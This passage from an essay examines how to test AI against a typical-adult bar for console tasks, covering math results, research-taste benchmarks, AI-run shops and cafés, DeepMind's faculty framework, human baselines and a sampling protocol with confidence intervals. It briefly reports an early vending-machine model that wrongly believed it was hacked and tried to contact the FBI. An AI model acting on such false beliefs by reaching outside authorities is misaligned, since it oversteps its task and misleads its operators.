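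VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still choose the problems and supply the first strategies, so the proof isn't an example of an AI working alone at a console. But the human part is shrinking, and it doesn't always require a specialist. The article also mentions a 16-year-old high school senior who solved several combinatorics conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

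In May, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI was still mostly reusing techniques from published mathematics. That month, AI also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT quoted by 张, saw real conceptual progress in that result because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on existing ideas. The Riemann proof came six months later, so neither judgement is a reliable guide to the limits of what AI can do.

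Expertise does not guarantee breadth, since models this good at mathematics still have trouble with easy questions. Four days after the release of the Riemann proof, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right, but on average they were consistently right across a whole family only 85.8% of the time.

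Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four independent prompts right gets all four right about 89% of the time. It is still odd for a system to help prove the Riemann hypothesis but sometimes miscount mugs. The finding matters less for a text console, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

Ordinary office work gives better evidence about what models can do through text. Hong reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among the models that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Most of Epoch's staff would make no progress on the Riemann hypothesis, but they have the breadth to do their jobs without that expertise. The models still don't do those jobs well enough, despite having a great deal of expertise.

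### Judging which research is worth doing

Software can check a proof quickly, but nobody can tell as quickly whether a research project is a good idea. Scientists call the ability to judge this "taste", and it is easy to test through text because a research proposal is a document.

In *TASTE*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2026, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for chance. With so few pairs, the model's margin of error is about 10 points either way, so it may have done hardly better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two others close to it.

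Experts can share a fashion or a blind spot, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee being right. They also often disagree with each other, as the human figure of 77% shows. A stronger test would be to track the proposals for a few years and check which ones produced useful results.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to this. It gave six language models the scientific literature up to 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields. It then compared the proposals with papers that scientists in those fields published in 2026. The models often picked the same topics and methods as the scientists, but rarely proposed the same concrete plans.

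To test whether proposals that resembled no human paper were brilliant ideas that everyone else had missed, experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI's proposals came closest to the human ones in presentation and were furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. Those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

The comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because published papers leave out the many ideas that scientists drop after a week. A fairer human baseline would include those ideas. Still, the gap in expected success fits the *TASTE* result, and both come from tasks that a scientist could do at a text console.

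An adult with no scientific training would probably do no better than chance on *TASTE*. The models' poor results are therefore evidence against the claim that AI matches research specialists across their work, but not evidence that it falls short of an ordinary person at the same console.

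## How many failures are allowed, and how to test the whole bar

A model that misjudges research proposals may still clear the console bar, but failing at something most adults can do is more serious. The words "almost any task" seem to allow a few such failures, but some people think AGI can't have any.

### One failure is enough

The commenter on *AGI is Here* who wanted AI to beat half of human participants on every computer task would allow no failures on computer tasks that a typical person can do. If anyone can name one such task that an AI can't do, the commenter considers that AI "unambiguously narrow". By their definition, narrow AI does some things as well as a person but not others. If AGI can also have exceptions, they see no difference between the two, and would just call the system a useful tool.

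This rule is easy to apply because a challenger only has to find one task and show that ordinary people can do it and the AI can't. Nobody has to list every human task or decide how much each one counts. Developers also can't hide a weakness by improving the average on other tasks.

People would fail some tasks too. Suppose a test has 300 tasks, and 95% of adults can do each one. The average adult then fails 15 of them. If the failures were independent, the chance of passing all 300 would be 0.95<sup>300</sup>, or about one in five million. Someone who is good at one task is often good at others, so the real chance would be higher, but most adults would still fail at least one task.

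An AI can also fail a task by chance. If it makes a mistake once in a thousand tasks, a challenger who tries several thousand will almost certainly find one. A sensible version of the rule would therefore count a failure only if the AI keeps failing at similar tasks and most people don't.

### A stated share of tasks

Another commenter replied that an AI would always be unable to do a few things, and that people would be tempted to call it AGI anyway if those things seemed unimportant. A third borrowed an analogy from a talk by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which hikers climbing into a cloud see less and less but can't say which step took them inside it.

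An examiner can set the required share of tasks, just as hikers can agree that they are in a cloud once they can see less than 50 metres. Any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but people and AI can be held to the same one, and the examiner can estimate the share each completes from a sample of tasks. The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage uses this kind of rule, requiring success on eight of its ten tasks.

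The weakness of this approach is that the share depends on how the examiner counts tasks. Suppose an AI can write any letter but can't keep a calendar up to date. If the list has 19 kinds of letter and one calendar task, the AI scores 95%. If the examiner counts all letters as one task, it scores 50%.

It makes sense for the console bar to require an AI to pass a high share of tasks overall and a minimum share in each domain, or broad kind of task. This would allow an AI to fail some tasks, as people do, but would rule out one that is hopeless at a whole kind of everyday work.

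### Everyday failures in 2026

#### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI by letting it run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people greet customers and fill the shelves.

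Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that after about four months the shop had just under $62,000 of its original $100,000 left, so it was down about $38,000. Huxiu gave the loss as $62,000, apparently confusing it with the money that remained. The shop had taken in about $25,000 for 800 items, but the computing for Luna alone had cost about $26,000. Luna had also failed to get a permit for the awning and the shop sign, which one employee said a human manager would have dealt with long ago.

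Luna also had memory problems. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance rules it had written itself. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a report that Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it. The same employee called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

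Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Mona handled the setup well. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, it arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But in about the first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

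Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others too late for the café to sell sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

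*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still struggling in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running Mona often cost as much as the day's sales or more.

The losses alone are weak evidence without comparable accounts from first-time human managers, who would also have needed a salary. The forgotten rules and repeated requests are stronger evidence, because most adults would remember a policy they had written for their own staff.

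Both businesses test more than text skills. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's agent interviewed applicants by phone, and the coaster mistake came from a photograph. But ordering bread, applying for a permit and following a written policy can all be done at a text console.

#### Online businesses and vending machines

Businesses that exist mostly online are closer to console tasks. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think of their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses on its website had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. The largest loss was $503, at Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales. No scores exist for people given the same task, and many people might lose money too.

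An AI's failure at a task can quickly become out of date, as happened with running vending machines. In a simulation of a year in the vending business, an early model became convinced that its bank account had been hacked, and it tried to contact the FBI. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a summary of the company's own account, reports that Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human baseline by May 2025. By the end of 2025, the best models could run real vending machines at a profit. Benjamin Todd's claim that AI is worse than almost everyone at running a vending machine therefore needs a new test, especially for cases where nobody is trying to scam the AI.

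#### Long office processes

Scores for office work are also low. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on office processes in AutomationBench. AGI Society lists two other OpenAI results for the model, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It gives no human scores for any of these tests.

Long processes are hard partly because small errors add up. If an AI gets each step right 97% of the time, it has a 54% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake (0.97<sup>20</sup>). People make mistakes too, but they often notice them. A clerk who sends an invoice to the wrong address may realise it when nobody pays. The final result therefore depends on how well the clerk checks and corrects the work, as well as on how often each step is right the first time.

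#### Learning on the job

According to Huxiu, Astra loses the shorthand it invents for a new puzzle when the task ends. A person who had worked out a useful notation would probably use it again in later tasks.

Written notes may make up for some of this, as Greg Brockman argued, but the San Francisco shop is a warning that the agent also has to find a written rule months later, when an employee is late again.

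### DeepMind's ten faculties

A list of embarrassing mistakes can show that an AI has weaknesses, but not how its abilities compare with people's overall. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing ten mental faculties, the last two of which combine several of the others. The console tasks in the table are invented examples.

| Faculty | What it covers | Possible console task |
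|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information | Find a misspelled name in a contract |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Write a clear notice |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Spot the one urgent email among 80 |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Pick up a new way to code repairs |
| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | Recall on Thursday what a tenant said on Monday |
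| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Work out who may park from four rules |
| Metacognition | Knowing what one knows | Say how likely an answer is to be wrong |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back and switching approach | Drop an old procedure when the rules change |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions | Get a stalled repair moving again |
| Social cognition | Understanding people and responding well | Calm down two angry neighbours |

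Burnell and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, the examiner gives the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Developers shouldn't have seen the tasks, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people, and they should come in several formats because the layout of a question can by itself make a system do well or badly.

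Second, a large group of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The group should represent the adult population, but include only people with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma.

Third, the examiner turns the results into a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. An AI that scores higher than 70% of the people on memory is at the 70th percentile for memory. A system below the median on any faculty has significant weaknesses, in their view, and is likely to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. At the 99th percentile on all ten, it would match almost anyone in the group, though they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

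Burnell and colleagues propose something close to the rule that one failure is enough, applied to whole faculties. An AI may get individual memory questions wrong, but if its memory as a whole lags behind people's, they say it can't match the generality of human intelligence.

Being above the median on all ten faculties is still hard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it (0.5<sup>10</sup>). In practice, people who are good at one tend to be good at others, so more people would manage it, but a typical adult would still fall below the median on at least one. As with the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, a low minimum for each faculty would be fairer.

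Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose nearly every adult gets 19 or 20 out of 20 on an easy memory test, and an AI gets 18. It lands near the bottom of the human range, though its memory is only slightly worse. A score of 3 would put it in almost the same place, so the examiner should publish the raw scores too.

The framework is mostly a plan. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which include some of the skills Luna and Mona seemed to lack. Huxiu reports that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in five areas. Burnell and colleagues say that their tests can't replace trials of a system on the work it will do, and that researchers still need to learn how weakness in a faculty affects that work.

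### Getting a human baseline right

Whether an AI appears to beat people can depend on how the examiner tests the people. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HumanVQA*. They asked people questions about 960 pictures under four sets of conditions, and gave 20 AI models the same questions.

In the hardest condition, people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and they got 67% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right. Of the same 20 models, tested on the same pictures, 13 beat people in the first condition but only six did in the second.

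Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Just over half gave no human score. Another 28% gave one without saying how many people took the test, and only one report mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues recommend using the same questions and scoring for people and models, and publishing the test conditions, the number of people who answered each question and how often those people agreed.

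A text console can't show pictures, but the same problem can arise with a long document. People will probably do worse if they have to read a 40-page lease before they see the question than if they know from the start to look for the rule on pets.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities in AI, has a useful checklist for human baselines. A report should give:

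- the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- their scores, and any differences between their test and the AI's
- the conditions of the test, including the resources that people could use

If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and give another point of comparison, such as expert judgement. For a console test, it would also help to report how many people gave up. If 30 out of 100 people quit halfway through and the report leaves them out of the human score, that score may be much too high.

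### Ng's test with undisclosed tasks

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes the Turing-AGI Test to stop developers from preparing for particular questions. A judge designs several days of work for a test subject, which is either an AI or a skilled professional. The subject uses a computer with internet access, a browser and the video-calling program Zoom, and doesn't know in advance what the work will be.

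In Ng's example, the judge trains the AI or person being tested to work in a call centre, then has them take calls and gives them feedback while they work. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. This tests learning during a job, which separate short tasks mostly don't measure.

Ng's main complaint about ordinary tests is that developers know what is in them. Even if developers don't train a model on the exact questions, they keep the changes that raise the model's score. A judge who can choose any kind of work is much harder to prepare for.

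The call centre would have to become a chat service to fit a text console. The comparison with a skilled professional is also stricter than the console bar, unless the examiner chooses a specialist as the reference person. The larger problem is that one job is weak evidence about "almost any" task. An AI might do very well at customer service and badly at planning a funeral. Ng doesn't say how many jobs or judges the test needs, and if two AI systems get different jobs, one may do better just because its job was easier.

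### A protocol for the console bar

For example, an examiner could combine Ng's secret tasks with a large sample and a proper human baseline. The reference person could be a typical adult, and the AI would have to make a reasonable attempt at 95% of tasks.

1. Define the pool of tasks. The examiner writes down the rules for including a task before testing any AI. A task might qualify if it takes no more than a day and at least half of a trial group of adults can make a reasonable attempt at it through the console.
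2. Sample across domains. The examiner divides the pool into 30 domains, such as household bills, travel plans, teaching and simple programming, and draws ten tasks at random from each. That gives 300 tasks. The random draw lets the examiner draw conclusions about tasks that weren't chosen.
3. Keep the tasks secret. People outside AI companies write them, and the examiner uses each one only once.
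4. Test people at the same console. A new group of adults does the tasks with the same tools, instructions and time as the AI. It has to be a new group because the trial group helped to choose the tasks, so its scores on them would be too high.
5. Grade blind. Two graders mark each attempt against the standard set for that task, without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI. Since AI writing can be recognisable, the graders also guess who produced each attempt. If they are usually right, the grading wasn't really blind.
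6. Repeat the AI's runs. The AI does each task five times, starting afresh each time. The first run counts towards the pass rate, and the others show how reliable the AI is. People can't start afresh because they remember the task, so the examiner uses more people instead.
7. Let challengers search for failures. Outsiders get access to the AI for a few weeks and try to find everyday tasks that it can't do.

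The challengers' results shouldn't go into the pass rate, because challengers look for failures on purpose. Suppose one of them finds that the AI can't rearrange a set of appointments when one person cancels. Someone else then writes 20 new tasks of the same kind and gives them to the AI and a group of adults. If the AI fails two, the first failure was probably a slip. If it fails 17 and most adults pass, the AI has a weakness that the sampled tasks didn't reveal.

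This makes the single-counterexample rule useful. One failure is a reason to look closer, and repeated failure at something people find easy can count against the AI even if its average is excellent.

### What 291 passes would show

Suppose the AI passes 291 of the 300 tasks, or 97%. That is above the 95% it needs, but the examiner tested only a sample, and another 300 tasks from the same pool might have given a different result.

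A confidence interval shows how much the result could vary. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true pass rate in about 95% of repeated tests. (This 95% has nothing to do with the pass mark.) The Wilson interval is a good choice when the pass rate is close to 100%. Its formula is:

(*p* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/4*n*<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + *z*<sup>2</sup>/*n*)

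Here *p* is the observed pass rate, 0.97, *n* is the number of tasks, 300, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 94.4% to 98.4%. The true rate could be slightly below 95%, so the examiner hasn't shown that the AI clears the bar.

The simpler formula in many introductory textbooks gives a range of 95.1% to 98.9%, which would let the AI pass, but it is less accurate for rates this close to 100%. Because the choice of formula can change the result, the examiner should make it before seeing the data.

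| Result | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval | Shows a true rate above 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 291 of 300 | 97.0% | 94.4% to 98.4% | No |
| 293 of 300 | 97.7% | 95.3% to 98.9% | Yes |
| 485 of 500 | 97.0% | 95.1% to 98.2% | Yes |

With 300 tasks, the AI can fail at most seven. With 500 tasks, a 97% pass rate is just enough. Running the same 300 tasks five times isn't equivalent to running 1,500 different tasks, because the extra runs give no information about tasks the examiner never drew.

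The examiner also needs to know how people did. If typical adults pass only 92% of the tasks, a 95% pass mark is higher than the reference person can reach. The AI in this example would probably be better than the typical adult, but it would not have shown that it meets the bar. The examiner can set the pass mark after testing people, but should do so before testing the AI.

#### When all the failures are in one place

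Now suppose that all nine failures are in the same domain, arrangements that change over several days. The AI passed one of the ten tasks there and all 290 of the others. Its overall score is still 97%, the same as if the failures were spread across nine domains. But it would probably fail if a user asked it to organise a house move.

Ten tasks are enough to reveal a gap this large. The Wilson interval for one pass out of ten runs from about 2% to 40%, so the true rate in that domain is very probably below half. Proving that a domain is fine takes more tasks, because even with ten passes out of ten, the interval goes down to 72%.

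Smaller clusters of failures can also arise by chance. Suppose the AI's true pass rate is 95% in every domain. The probability of three or more failures in any particular domain is only about 1%, but with 30 domains, there is a 29% probability that at least one will have that many. The examiner should therefore give the AI another 30 or so new tasks in any weak domain before deciding that it has a gap.

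### What remains hard

#### No agreed list of human tasks

The numbers above depend on the pool, and there is no agreed list of what people can do. AGI Society reviews proposals ranging from Turing's game to tests of robots and scientific discovery, and says there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Lists of jobs are a useful start, but they leave out what people do outside work, such as writing wedding speeches, arguing with schools about their children and helping their parents cancel subscriptions.

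Even with a complete list, the examiner would have to decide how much each task counts. Counting every kind of task once gives a wedding speech as much weight as answering email. Weighting tasks by the time people spend on them would give very little weight to important but rare ones, such as arranging care for a dying relative. The examiner could publish the results under both methods. If the AI passes under one and fails under the other, whether it cleared the bar depends on the method.

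#### Training on the test

Secret tasks don't stay secret for long. Leading models usually run on computers that their developers or business partners control, so the text of each task must be sent to those computers during the test. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or study the text, but the examiner may have no way to check. Using each task only once limits how much a leak can affect the results.

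Developers can also train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the secret ones. The model may really learn those skills, but, as with the law exam, its score would be weaker evidence of how well it does other kinds of work. If challengers and judges invented unusual tasks, as Ng suggests, the results would help show whether the model can also do work unlike its training tasks.

#### Cost

If 20 adults did each of the 300 tasks, they would make 6,000 attempts. At an average of one hour each and $25 an hour, those attempts would cost $150,000, not including marking. The AI would make 1,500 attempts, which would cost another $600,000 at $400 each, about what ARC Prize spent on each of Astra's games. Shorter tasks would be much cheaper, but they would leave out the kind of work that seems hardest for current systems.

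The examiner also has to replace the secret tasks for each new test. Developers release new models every few months, so the examiner would need either a steady budget or a smaller test with less certain results.

#### Long tasks

A shop that runs for five months gives a single result, so an examiner would need hundreds of shops to get 300 results. For a fair comparison, people would also have to run similar shops, but customers differ from street to street.

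The AI may also change before the test ends. Andon Labs found that its shop and café improved as the models got better, according to technews. A year's accounts from a business like this may therefore reflect the work of several models. If the examiner kept the original model throughout, the result would apply to an AI that most people had stopped using.

Simulation is faster and cheaper, because software can play the suppliers, tenants and tradespeople, and an AI can work through a year of messages in much less than a year. But the examiner then has to show that the simulated people behave like real ones, for example that a simulated plumber is as hard to reach as a real plumber.
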